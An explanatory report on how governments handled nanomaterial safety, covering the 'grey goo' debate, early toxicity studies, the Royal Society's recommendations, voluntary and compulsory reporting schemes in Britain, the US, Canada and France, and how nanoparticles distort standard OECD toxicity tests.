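# Nanotechnology risk governance: how testing and oversight developed, and what the record implies for testing AI

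## Why very small particles posed a new problem for regulators

Nanotechnology is the design and production of materials and devices at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A nanomaterial consists of particles or structures with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, though legal definitions differ. Nanotechnology risk governance covers the testing of these materials for harm to people and the environment, and the rules on who may make and sell them. Governments had to take it up from about 2000, when they were spending heavily on nanotechnology research and the first products were already on sale. Most applied their existing laws on chemicals, food, cosmetics, pesticides and medicines, never wrote a law specifically for nanotechnology, and judged safety largely one product at a time.

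A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, and a fingernail grows about one nanometre every second, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme for the field. Many people own something nanoscale without knowing it. The NISE Network, a group of American science museums and educators, lists computer chips, stain-resistant clothing with tiny "whiskers" on the fibres, tennis rackets and golf clubs strengthened with carbon, and sunblocks with particles of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide too small to leave a white film on the skin. The rackets contain carbon nanotubes, long thin cylinders of carbon atoms that scientists discovered in 1991, six years after they discovered ball-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes.

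Some nanoparticles were already being sold in bulk by 2001. One American supplier, Nanophase, shipped more than 250 tons of zinc oxide nanoparticles that year, according to *No Small Matter!* (2002), a pamphlet by ETC Group, a small Canadian campaigning organisation that features heavily in the rest of this report.

### What changes when particles get smaller

Part of the explanation is that the same amount of material has more surface when it is divided into smaller pieces. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *What Is So Special about “Nano”?* illustrates this with a solid cube 1 centimetre on a side, which has 6 square centimetres of surface. Dividing it into pieces 1 millimetre on a side gives 1,000 cubes, each with 6 square millimetres of surface, for a total of 60 square centimetres.

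When a cube is cut into smaller cubes, their total surface area is six times the original volume divided by the width of each small cube, so cubes a tenth as wide have ten times the total surface. If a 1-centimetre cube, about the size of a sugar cube, is cut into 1-nanometre cubes, ten million fit along each edge, which makes 10²¹ cubes with 6 square nanometres of surface each. SERC (2019), a science-education centre at Carleton College in Minnesota, gives the total as 6 × 10⁷ square centimetres, or 6,000 square metres, a little less than the area of a football pitch.

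A solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface, so a gram of very fine powder can be far more reactive than a gram of coarse powder. ETC Group cited a catalyst that is about 100 times more reactive in particles of 10 nanometres than in particles of 1,000 nanometres, which matches the increase in surface area per gram. Engineers wanted this reactivity. Weixian Zhang, an environmental engineer at Lehigh University, had been pumping a slurry of iron nanoparticles into polluted ground since 2000. Hood (2004) reported in *Nanotechnology*, a survey of the field for an environmental health journal, that in most cases the iron neutralised the contaminants within days.

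At the bottom of the size range, quantum effects also change how a material interacts with light and electricity. Gold, for example, can look red or purple depending on the size of its particles. Small particles can also reach places that larger ones cannot. *25 years of research and regulation* (Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, 2025) notes that certain nanoparticles cross from the lungs into the blood, or travel from the olfactory bulb, behind the nose, into the brain, and so may harm an organ far from the one they entered. A drug designer may welcome this ability to cross barriers, but a toxicologist has to treat it as a warning. In 2002 Jennifer West, a researcher at Rice University in Texas, said that proteins in the blood wrap themselves around a nanoparticle and may change shape and function as they do so.

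Rasmussen and colleagues report that metal and metal oxide nanoparticles have been more toxic than their larger counterparts in some cases but not in others. Regulators set a cut-off at 100 nanometres because they needed certainty, but nothing special happens at exactly that size. Some size-related risks may well arise above it, and the pharmaceutical industry uses an upper limit of 1,000 nanometres.

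Chemical and product laws identify a substance mainly by its composition, and toxicologists had tested the familiar substances in their ordinary, coarser forms. A nanoscale version had the same name and formula but might behave differently. One formula could also yield many nanomaterials, differing in size, shape and coating, so one set of safety data per substance might no longer be enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem early, when a panel drawing up rules for sunscreens had to decide whether nanoscale titanium dioxide was a new ingredient. The panel treated it as a grade of the titanium dioxide the agency had already approved. It also dropped the requirement that such a sunblock be opaque, which the new particles could not meet. The agency said it knew of no evidence of a safety concern, but hardly anyone had yet looked for any.

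### Hazard, exposure and two levels of testing

Hazard is the harm a material can do, exposure is how much of it reaches someone, and risk combines the two. A mildly hazardous material that millions of people breathe every day may therefore pose more risk than a very hazardous one that never leaves a sealed container.

Testing can examine the material itself, apart from any particular use (technology-level testing), or a particular product or use, with its own users, doses and conditions (application-level testing).

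Carbon nanotubes show the difference between testing at the technology level and at the application level. By 2002 the French firm Babolat was putting them into a tennis racquet, and other companies were looking into using them in radial tyres. A toxicologist working at the technology level would expose cells or an animal's lungs to nanotubes and look for damage, and her findings about the hazard would be relevant to both products. A tester working at the application level would study exposure, which differs greatly between the two. For the racquet, the tester needs to know whether any nanotubes escape when the frame cracks or someone sands it down. A tyre wears away in normal use, and old tyres end up in backyards, landfills and lake bottoms, which is why two of the Rice University scientists singled them out as a worry.

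Tests on a finished racquet or tyre would not cover the worker who tips dry nanotube powder into a mixing vat earlier in production. Even a good cell test would not show how much powder that worker inhales. Testing the material and testing the product each leave a gap that the other has to fill, and in practice governments had to work out which of the two their laws would require anyone to do.

### From runaway machines to particles in the lung

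The first public fears about nanotechnology were about tiny machines rather than powders. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", devices about the size of a bacterium that would build things molecule by molecule. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) compared them to computer-driven looms far smaller than a full stop, with sticky arms that would follow a program, repeatedly seizing single atoms and pressing them together until they bonded. One assembler could make almost nothing large enough to see, so the scheme needed vast numbers of them, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers.

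Drexler himself warned that self-copying machines could escape into the wild, feed on living matter and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as "grey goo". The Foresight Institute, which he founded, still reproduces the passage containing the warning.

Self-replicating nanotechnology stayed a specialist's worry until April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy called it a clear danger and proposed "relinquishment", meaning that societies should agree not to develop technologies that are too dangerous. The historian Patrick McCray, in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, points out that the timing was bad for the field's promoters, because Congress was about to vote on President Clinton's new National Nanotechnology Initiative. Congress still funded the initiative,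 and less than 1% of the $464 million allocated for the 2001 financial year went to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In late 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a corporation's swarm of nanobots hunts people, brought the fear to a much larger public, and by 2003 Prince Charles was among those voicing concern.

Meanwhile, a separate argument had started about materials already on sale. In March 2002 the EPA held a fact-finding meeting in Washington with scientists from Rice University. Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer at Rice, told officials that nanoparticles built up in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells absorbed them. If bacteria took them up too, he said, the particles could enter the food chain. He also asked whether carbon nanotubes would be the next asbestos.

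ETC Group, which had spent years campaigning against genetically modified crops, based *No Small Matter!* on that meeting. The pamphlet called on heads of state at the World Summit on Sustainable Development, due in Johannesburg that August, to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and begin a worldwide evaluation of their effects. It had very few toxicity studies to cite, and it based its case on that lack. It argued that companies were selling tons of particles that had not been tested or regulated, even though larger particles of the same materials had been. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest (2002) quoted ETC's director, Pat Mooney, as astonished by how many companies and regulatory agencies had downloaded the document.

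The scope of ETC Group's proposed moratorium changed over time. In 2002 the group called for a halt to commercial production. When ETC Group (2003) renewed the call the following April, it referred to synthetic nanomaterials made in the laboratory and in some cases commercialised. By July 2004 the group said its demand had covered laboratory use since mid-2002. A halt to research would have been very different from a halt to sales, because it would also have stopped toxicologists from studying the materials.

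McCray groups ETC with Joy and Crichton among those who raised alarms about hypothetical technologies before concern moved to real materials. That fits the popular debate, but it is less fair to ETC's 2002 pamphlet, which is almost entirely about titanium dioxide, nanotubes, fullerenes and other materials companies were then making.

American legislators chose to fund nanotechnology rather than pause it. In November 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised nearly $3.7 billion for research and development but gave no agency new powers over products. President Bush signed it the next month. Supporters of the field still feared a public backlash like the one in Europe against genetically modified food, and they saw safety research as a way to protect the investment. Scientific American's *Nanotech*, written that year, discussed the new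 funding alongside the European backlash. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed the Rice University centre for nanotechnology and the environment, had warned Congress in April that a new technology could go from "wow into yuck and ultimately into bankrupt".

Hood gathered the first results, which came in 2004. Chiu-Wing Lam of NASA placed a suspension of carbon nanotubes directly into the lungs of mice and found granulomas, lesions that can interfere with the uptake of oxygen. David Warheit of the chemicals company DuPont did a similar experiment on rats, and at the highest dose 15% of the animals suffocated because clumps of nanotubes had blocked their airways. Günter Oberdörster, a toxicologist at the University of Rochester, showed that inhaled nanoparticles collected in the nasal passages, lungs and brains of rats. His daughter Eva Oberdörster kept largemouth bass for 48 hours in water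 containing fullerenes and found oxidative stress, a sign of inflammation, in their brains.

Newspapers reported that the fish study had found brain damage, but the researcher disputed this and called her findings "a yellow light, not a red one". That description roughly fits the whole group of studies, which tested for hazards at the level of the technology. Lam's and Warheit's experiments with nanotubes bypassed normal breathing and, as Hood noted, did not reflect real-world exposures. When an animal choked on a clump of fibres, the result reflected the dose as much as the material. The experiments did establish that nanotubes and fullerenes are biologically active, so nobody could reasonably go on assuming that they were harmless because carbon is familiar.

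As the particle studies came in, the most prominent proponent of the machine scenario backed away from it. In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that large-scale molecular manufacture did not need self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific answer to the fear of grey goo. Drexler did not claim that runaway replicators were physically impossible, and a press report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still described them as possible in theory. But if nobody needed to build them, regulators had little to regulate. A month later ETC Group, in *Nanotech* (2004), observed that officials in Europe and North America were openly discussing the risks of nanoscale materials,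 in sharp contrast to the year before.

### What the Royal Society recommended

The most influential statement of the new position was *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published on 29 July 2004 by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The British government had asked them for an independent study in June 2003. The report's summary describes nanoparticles as one small area of nanotechnologies, and the academies saw an immediate need in that area for research on health and the environment and for regulation to control exposure. They judged that most of the field raised no new safety problem.

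The academies recommended that regulators treat a chemical in the form of nanoparticles or nanotubes as a new substance, even if the ordinary form was already on the market. They wanted an independent scientific committee to assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them into consumer products such as cosmetics, and they wanted labels to disclose those ingredients. Factories and laboratories, they said, should handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and keep them out of waste streams. They also recommended that governments prohibit the deliberate release of free nanoparticles to clean up pollution until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. This prohibition would cover methods like Zhang's iron slurry. Given research and regulation along these lines, the academies saw no case for a moratorium.

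The proposals called for testing at both levels. Companies would have had to supply data on the material itself because it would count as a new substance, and the committee would have reviewed the material as used. The proposals also reversed the reasoning of the FDA's sunscreen panel, because a change in size alone would be enough to reopen the question of safety.

Both sides could find support in the report. Campaigners at Corporate Watch (2004) read it as a vindication and alleged that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had commissioned it to "park" the controversy. The foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) described the purpose more mildly, as creating a regulatory system that would address public concerns and still let the technology develop in a responsible and innovative way.

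### Old laws or a new one

The shift in focus from machines to particles strongly influenced what kind of regulation people thought possible. No agency was responsible for self-replicating robots, so anyone who took grey goo seriously had to consider a ban or an entirely new regulatory regime. Reynolds, writing in 2003 with Drexler's assemblers in mind, considered a ban, restriction to the military, and modest regulation alongside open civilian research, and preferred the last. A particle in a sunscreen, by contrast, already had a regulator.

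People argued about how to regulate nanotechnology largely through comparisons, and McCray's *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2* shows how much depended on which one they picked. Those who thought of it as an invisible global threat, like radioactive fallout, were drawn towards a ban. Those who saw a set of laboratory techniques could cite the research guidelines that American scientists and officials drew up for genetic engineering in the 1970s. For those who saw a new form of matter, asbestos was the obvious precedent and chemicals law the obvious way to regulate it. A single nanotechnology law was problematic because it would have had to cover all of these at once, along with products such as computer chips and stain-proof trousers.

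In *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2006), Marchant and Sylvester, law professors at Arizona State University, set out the arguments then being made for waiting to regulate. One was that too little was known to write sensible rules. Legislators would produce compromises, and statutes are very hard to amend, so a law written in ignorance might govern the field long after more was known. Regulation might also discourage research or distract from it. Rasmussen and colleagues recall that some scientists argued for staying within chemicals law, on the grounds that many of the supposedly new problems had already come up with other chemicals.

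Marchant and Sylvester also found plausible reasons to act immediately. Delay could turn nanotechnology into another "Frankenfood" affair, in which the public refuses to believe later proof of safety, and companies and investors dislike not knowing what the rules will be. Greenpeace's chief scientist, Douglas Parr, took the precautionary position that nanomaterials should be considered hazardous until proven otherwise.

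Extending existing law to nanomaterials offered governments a middle course between these positions. They could truthfully say that some regulation already applied, and they avoided drafting a statute for a field nobody could define. In theory it was also quick, because the agencies, inspectors and penalties already existed.

The objections to this middle course were strong. ETC Group had predicted in 2002 that oversight would be fragmented and case by case, as with biotechnology, and that companies would claim novelty to obtain patents and familiarity to avoid regulation. The old laws also varied in strength. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the American law on industrial chemicals, was so weak that in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, despite decades of evidence of harm, because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" control.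 The EPA was therefore poorly placed to use the same law to restrict nanotubes based on a few rat studies.

The main argument for waiting, that too little was known to write a new law, was weaker than its supporters supposed, because the same ignorance would also have kept officials from applying existing laws properly. An official reviewing a food additive or a pesticide needs hazard data on the particle in question and a test method that works on particles, and in 2004 officials often had neither.

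Marchant and Sylvester expected regulators to extend existing schemes only until more formal and directed frameworks replaced them. That has happened only in part. Some legislators, above all in the European Union, have since added definitions and special provisions for nanomaterials to their existing laws, but they have not replaced those laws. In 2013 the council of the OECD, the organisation through which the richer countries coordinate chemical testing, recommended that its members keep using their existing legal frameworks, adapted to nanomaterials. In the mid-2000s much of that adaptation had yet to be done. More basically, where the law treated a nanoscale ingredient as the same substance as before, its maker often had no duty to tell anyone that the particles were now smaller.

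## Voluntary reporting in Britain and the United States, and the turn to compulsion

Regulators in the mid-2000s did not know which companies made or imported nanomaterials, in what amounts, or what safety data those companies held, because companies often had no duty to report. Friends of the Earth and the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, kept public lists of products, but the lists relied largely on advertising. They could therefore include products labelled "nano" that contained no nanomaterial, and would omit products whose makers did not disclose that they used one.

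Britain and the United States both decided to ask companies for this information before requiring it. Defra (2006), Britain's environment ministry, said it did not yet have enough evidence to justify a compulsory scheme. This was somewhat circular, since Defra wanted the companies' data to find out which controls were justified, but treated a duty to supply it as a control that itself needed justifying. Defra also argued that a voluntary scheme would not delay the collection of important data.

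### The British scheme

Defra sent its proposal to more than 120 organisations in March 2006 and received 37 replies. Most respondents supported it, but civil society groups thought it was not precautionary enough, and several respondents wanted a compulsory scheme from the start. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) called the scheme a reasonable way to get information quickly if industry contributed. They warned that volunteers might supply unrepresentative data, and said Defra should make the scheme compulsory "without delay" if participation was poor. They also noted that the scheme would start more than two years after their report on nanotechnologies.

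The scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008. It covered engineered nanomaterials that were "free", meaning not fixed inside a solid, and had at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. Defra set this limit above the usual 100 nanometres to allow for novel effects in larger particles. The scheme had no minimum quantity and was open to universities as well as companies. Defra asked for the material's physical and toxicological properties and the test methods behind the results, but only where participants already had the data. It did not expect them to fill in every field on the form, and it promised to treat the answers as confidential unless the owner agreed otherwise.

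Few companies replied, and Defra had nine submissions by October 2007. That month, the American lawyer Lynn Bergeson reported in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (2007) that a government advisory committee wanted clearer guidance to raise participation. The total was still nine in May 2008, she reported in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2008). By then Defra was paying for a telephone survey of companies and researchers, and offering advice or site visits to anyone willing to report.

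Defra's seventh quarterly report raised the total to 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from academia. CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009) gives the same count for the whole two-year pilot. The latest figure is 13, given by the science minister, Lord Drayson, in July 2009 evidence published in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010). He had said 12 earlier in the same session, so his figure may be approximate, but two late submissions would explain the increase from 11. He also said that Defra had approached about 40 companies.

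At the launch, Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* reported that Lord Rooker, a Defra minister, considered it critical for as many companies and organisations as possible to take part. Three years later Ian Dalton, a Defra official, told the Lords that the ministry had never aimed for complete coverage and had mainly wanted to learn about companies' difficulties and research priorities. Thirteen replies were few even for that more modest aim, and Drayson called the response disappointing.

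### The American programme

Unlike Defra, the EPA already had the power, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, to demand existing information from chemical companies and, on certain conditions, to order tests. It still chose to begin with voluntary reporting. The agency held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005, and that November an advisory committee outlined a possible voluntary programme. The EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, more than two and a half years after the meeting.

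The EPA's launch notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), divided the programme into two parts. In the basic part, companies would submit what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and likely exposures, and how they managed the risks. The agency set a six-month target for these reports. In the in-depth part, companies would work with the EPA on a plan to produce new data, for example by testing for health hazards or measuring how much material escaped.

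The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. By the six-month target date it had heard from 16 companies and associations, and *EPA nanosafety scheme fails to draw industry* (Trager, 2008) reported that fewer had joined than expected. By 8 December the total had risen to 29, covering 123 nanomaterials. Four companies, all working with carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles, had agreed to join the in-depth part: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies.

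These figures come from EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), which lists the materials by company. Roughly half of the 123 materials came from one supplier, Strem Chemicals, whose entries included gold nanorods and "sugar-coated" gold nanoparticles. Many of the materials existed only for research and development. Very few submissions included any study of the material's toxicity or its behavior in the environment.

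The EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful". It had learned how companies handled nanomaterials and received reports on 12 of the 14 materials the OECD had chosen for international safety testing. In the same document, the agency acknowledged that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported, along with nearly two-thirds of the chemicals on which commercial nanomaterials were based. It also concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

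In a 2009 press release, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety*, the American environmental group Environmental Defense Fund used the EPA's own data to argue that the agency had "squandered precious time". According to the group, the submissions covered less than 10% of more than 1,000 commercial nanomaterials and only one-seventh of the underlying chemical structures. Its senior scientist, Richard Denison, later corrected the number of commercial nanomaterials to more than 1,800 in *Nano Confessions*.

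The two sides' fractions differ mainly because they have different denominators. No official list of nanomaterials existed, so the EPA built its own from two unofficial sources, the company Nanowerk's catalogue of materials for sale and the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products. The agency counted a chemical as commercial if Nanowerk listed at least five product forms of it, or if it seemed to be in at least one product in the Wilson Center's inventory.

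| Measure | In the programme | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals with a nanoscale form, including research materials | 34 | 234 | 15% |
| Chemicals with a commercial nanoscale form | 28 | 91 | 31% |
| The same, where the submission itself showed commercial production | 15 | 91 | 16% |
| Individual nanomaterials likely to be on sale | 123 | over 1,800 | under 7% |

The first row matches the Environmental Defense Fund's figure of one-seventh. The second corresponds to the EPA's statement that "nearly two-thirds" were unreported, although 28 out of 91 leaves slightly more than two-thirds missing. The third row reflects less well on the agency, because 13 of those 28 chemicals were reported only as research materials.

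These percentages are approximate. The EPA's two sources included foreign suppliers and products outside the reach of the chemicals law, such as cosmetics, which made the gap look larger. But the 123 submissions included research materials, as well as nanotubes and fullerenes that the agency had removed from the Nanowerk total, which made the gap look smaller. On every measure, the programme still missed at least two-thirds of what the EPA was looking for. The Environmental Defense Fund had the stronger case, because the programme was meant to support decisions about safety and had gathered hardly any data on hazards.

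### Why companies did not report

Reporting took work, and Dalton told the Lords that companies had been put off because Defra asked for quite technical information. In the United States, several commenters had warned that the EPA's form could burden small and medium-sized businesses that were unfamiliar with the chemicals law.

Companies also worried about confidentiality. Many respondents had told Defra that industry was very unlikely to submit data that could help a competitor if it became public. Defra promised secrecy, but if someone requested the data under freedom of information law, it undertook only to consult the owner. Food companies also kept quiet because they remembered the public reaction to genetically modified crops. Members of the Lords committee had found them very unwilling to discuss their nanotechnology work.

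A company might also reasonably fear that its data would lead to regulation. The EPA used the submissions to identify several companies that should have filed legal notices for their nanotubes and fullerenes, so a company that volunteered information could find out that it was already breaking the law. New tests were also risky, because American law requires a company to tell the EPA if it obtains information showing that a chemical poses a substantial risk. A bad result therefore created a legal duty that the company could have avoided by not testing.

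Companies faced no penalty for failing to report. The industry might have avoided compulsory rules if most companies had reported, but a single company could leave the work to others and still benefit. The EPA warned that it would consider the response when deciding whether to use its legal powers, but this was a weak threat to any one company because a new rule would apply equally to those that had reported and those that had not.

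These incentives also affected what companies chose to send. The American submissions most often described uses, physical properties and safety practices, and relatively few contained health or environmental data. Denison took this as confirmation that hardly anyone had studied the materials properly. That is probably right, but under a voluntary scheme regulators cannot distinguish a company that has no data from one that withholds it. The EPA admitted that it could not tell whether participants had reported all their nanomaterials.

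### The case for asking first

Voluntary reporting is a form of soft law, meaning standards and commitments without legal force. Its supporters argued that it suited a field in which officials did not yet know what to ask. When the EPA consulted scientists in September 2007, some wanted it to collect as much information as possible about each material, while others wanted it to focus on the properties most likely to matter. A compulsory questionnaire written then could have imposed large costs and still collected the wrong information. A voluntary programme could also gather information on research materials that were still years from sale.

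Gabriel Aeppli, director of the London Centre for Nanotechnology, made a related argument in the Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA's nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*. He welcomed the British scheme because its flexible format meant paperwork should not deter innovation. In a parliamentary debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), a minister in the new coalition government hesitated to make companies report food products still under development, citing the Food Standards Agency's stronger argument that compulsion could drive research out of the country.

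The best example of what a willing company could do was the Nano Risk Framework, which DuPont and Environmental Defense, as the Environmental Defense Fund then called itself, published in June 2007. It set out six steps for a company considering a nanomaterial:

1. Describe the material and its intended uses.
2. Profile its properties, hazards and exposures over its whole life, from manufacture to disposal.
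3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Decide how to manage them.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, and document the reasons.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

Where data were missing, the company was to assume a reasonable worst case or run a test. This gave it a reason to test, because a good result would let it relax its precautions. DuPont tried the framework on a titanium dioxide product for protecting plastics from light, on carbon nanotubes in plastics, and on iron nanoparticles for cleaning up groundwater. It decided not to proceed with the iron until more was known. The framework combined testing of the material with an assessment of each use, which neither government's scheme required.

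A coalition of trade unions and campaigning groups, including ETC Group, had rejected the draft that April. It objected to a company and a single environmental group designing what might become a substitute for regulation. The framework also required resources and expertise that a small start-up would not have, and companies that used it did not have to send the results to a regulator. DuPont reported two materials to the EPA's basic programme but was not among the four companies in the in-depth part.

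Environmental Defense could support the framework and condemn the EPA's programme because it did not object to voluntary action as such. Denison, who had served on the EPA's advisory committee, said that a diverse group of stakeholders had urged the agency in 2005 to limit the basic programme to six months and to prepare compulsory rules at the same time. The EPA adopted six months only as a target and did not begin to draft the rules. The arguments about flexibility are persuasive for a short trial that shows officials what to ask before compulsory rules require everyone to answer. They are much less persuasive for an open-ended programme. Both governments also spent years preparing their voluntary schemes, which weakens the claim that such schemes are fast.

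### Compulsory reporting

In July 2009 a member of the Lords committee asked Drayson whether a voluntary scheme could be made to work. He replied that, on the evidence so far, he did not think it likely. The following March his ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, published a strategy in which it promised to explore a new reporting scheme covering products as well as materials. The government lost power two months later, and Britain never introduced a general compulsory register of nanomaterials.

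In early 2009, Canada was preparing a compulsory survey under its environmental protection law. Press reports described the survey as the first of its kind in the world. Companies would have had to report any nanomaterial they had made or imported in quantities above 1 kilogram in 2008. The plan stalled, and the government did not issue a compulsory questionnaire until July 2015. That survey listed 206 substances and applied to anyone who had made or imported more than 100 kilograms of any of them in nanoscale form in 2014. Companies reported roughly fifty of the 206, which gave officials a much shorter list to assess.

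In 2013 France became the first country to introduce a permanent register, R-Nano. Every company or laboratory that makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year must declare it to the government, with details including the quantity, the uses and the professional customers who received it. Each supplier passes a declaration number to its customers, who cite it in their own declarations, so officials can follow a material along the supply chain. The state can fine those who fail to declare.

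Companies made about 3,400 declarations in the first year, covering roughly 500,000 tonnes of material, and more than 10,000 in the second. Several companies may declare the same material, so the number of declarations is much larger than the number of materials and is not directly comparable with Britain's 13 submissions. The declarations do show how much commercial activity a government could find once reporting was mandatory. Most of the tonnage consisted of industrial powders that companies had produced for decades, such as silica and carbon black, which strengthens tyres.

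The French register tracks a material only as far as the last professional user, so shoppers cannot use it to find out what is in a particular face cream. ANSES, the French health and safety agency, reviewed the data in 2020 and found that most declarations described the particles too poorly to be of much use in assessing risk. Denmark and Belgium also set up registers, but the European Commission decided against one for the whole European Union and instead funded a website that gathers existing information.

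The United States took longest to act on its own findings. In January 2009 the EPA said it would consider how to use its powers to demand information and to require tests. It did not issue a rule requiring companies to report information until January 2017, and the rule took effect that August. Companies that had made, imported or processed a nanoscale chemical in the previous three years had until August 2018 to file a one-time report on its identity, production volume, uses, exposures and any existing health and safety data. Anyone planning to start later must normally report 135 days in advance.

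The rule covers particles of 1 to 100 nanometres only if they have unique and novel properties because of their size. It also exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million, which leaves out many of the start-ups that specialise in nanomaterials. The EPA has not published an inventory like the French one from the reports, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far the rule has closed the gap the agency identified in 2009. The EPA never issued the companion rule that would have required companies to test.

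Compulsory reporting therefore produced much better information about who was making what, but not much more about whether it was safe. None of the three countries' reporting rules required a company to carry out a new safety test. Even a willing company would have struggled to run one in 2006, when several respondents told Defra that many suitable measurement techniques did not yet exist. Laboratories had not standardised many of the techniques they did use, so two companies' results for the same powder might not be comparable.

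## The OECD programme to find out whether safety tests worked

Regulators in most rich countries rely on the same set of safety tests for chemicals. The OECD publishes them as test guidelines, each an agreed procedure for measuring one thing, such as whether a substance irritates skin or how much of it kills half the fish in a tank. Toxicologists had developed these procedures mainly for substances that dissolve, and in the mid-2000s nobody knew how many would give correct results for insoluble particles. In 2006 the OECD set up a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials, and one of its main jobs was to find out.

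The working party published a first review in 2009, for which reviewers read the guidelines but did not try them out. According to *EU Regulation of Nanobiocides*, they examined 24 guidelines on ecotoxicity (harm to organisms in the environment). They considered the basic principles sound, but all 24 gave too little guidance on describing the material, delivering it to the organisms, checking that it stayed the same during the test, and choosing a unit for the dose. The OECD concluded that many of its guidelines applied to nanomaterials, some only with conditions. It considered others inadequate because laboratories could not yet reliably measure, dose, deliver or track the particles.

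### How particles upset a standard test

In a common toxicity test, a laboratory grows a layer of human cells on the bottom of a small plastic well, covers them with nutrient liquid and adds the test substance. A day later a technician adds a dye that changes colour in living cells. The stronger the colour, the more cells have survived. At every step, particles can cause an artefact, which is a wrong result that comes from the test itself. Many of the examples below come from *U.S. Federal Agency Interests and Key Considerations for New Approach Methodologies* (Petersen, Ceger and colleagues, 2021), a review by scientists from several American agencies.

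The laboratory first has to establish what is in the sample. Rasmussen and colleagues describe one commercial carbon nanotube that contained 9.6% aluminium oxide and traces of cobalt and iron. If cells die after contact with this powder, the metals rather than the carbon may have killed them. A technician can check by filtering out the particles and testing the remaining liquid on fresh cells. Two samples of "the same" nanomaterial may also differ because they came from different suppliers or because one deteriorated in storage.

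The next step is to disperse the particles in liquid. Dry nanoparticles stick together, so most laboratories break up the clumps with ultrasound, but they use different amounts of energy and end up with clumps of different sizes. Petersen and colleagues recommend calibrating every ultrasound device by the heat it produces, so that all laboratories deliver the same energy. Some powders still will not mix with water unless the technician adds proteins or a detergent-like substance, which may itself affect the cells. Bengt Fadeel, a toxicologist at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, questions whether a test on particles forced into suspension still reflects the hazard of the material itself. He raises this concern in *Don't sweat the small stuff* (Fadeel and Sayre, 2023), a published conversation with the former EPA scientist Phil Sayre.

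The technician then adds a measured dose, say 10 micrograms per well. This is only the nominal dose, because the cells at the bottom are exposed only to the particles that reach them. Large, dense clumps sink quickly, so almost all of the dose may reach the cells, whereas small separate particles can stay suspended and buoyant ones float away from the cells. If two powders are equally harmful, the one that clumps may therefore look more toxic because more of it reached the cells. In a test on water fleas, which swim in open water, clumping can make a material look safer than it is because the particles sink out of reach.

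It is hard to measure the dose that the cells actually received. A laboratory can wash the cells and analyse them for titanium, for example, but this works poorly for carbon particles in a protein-rich liquid. It can also mislead for silver and zinc oxide, which can dissolve, so the metal in a cell may have arrived in solution rather than as particles. Computer models can estimate how much material settles, but the common ones suit only particles about as long as they are wide. The usual instrument for measuring clumps in liquid has a similar limitation, since it gives the size of an equivalent sphere even when the particles are rods or plates.

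Finally, the laboratory reads the colour by shining light through the well. Dark particles absorb some of that light, and the instrument may count this as dye, so dead cells appear alive. Other particles bind the dye and take it out of the liquid, so healthy cells appear dead. Laboratories can check for this by mixing the particles and the dye in a well without cells and seeing whether the reading changes. Petersen and colleagues found that researchers often omit such controls, and that no test of cell survival is immune to interference from all nanomaterials. They suggest running two different tests side by side.

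Other standard methods also have problems. The Ames test looks for mutations in bacteria, but some nanoparticles cannot get into bacterial cells, so a reassuring result may mean only that the particles stayed outside. The micronucleus test looks for chromosome damage in mammalian cells. One version uses the drug cytochalasin B to stop the cells from splitting in two, but it can also reduce the number of particles they take up. The OECD has proposed adding the particles first and the drug later.

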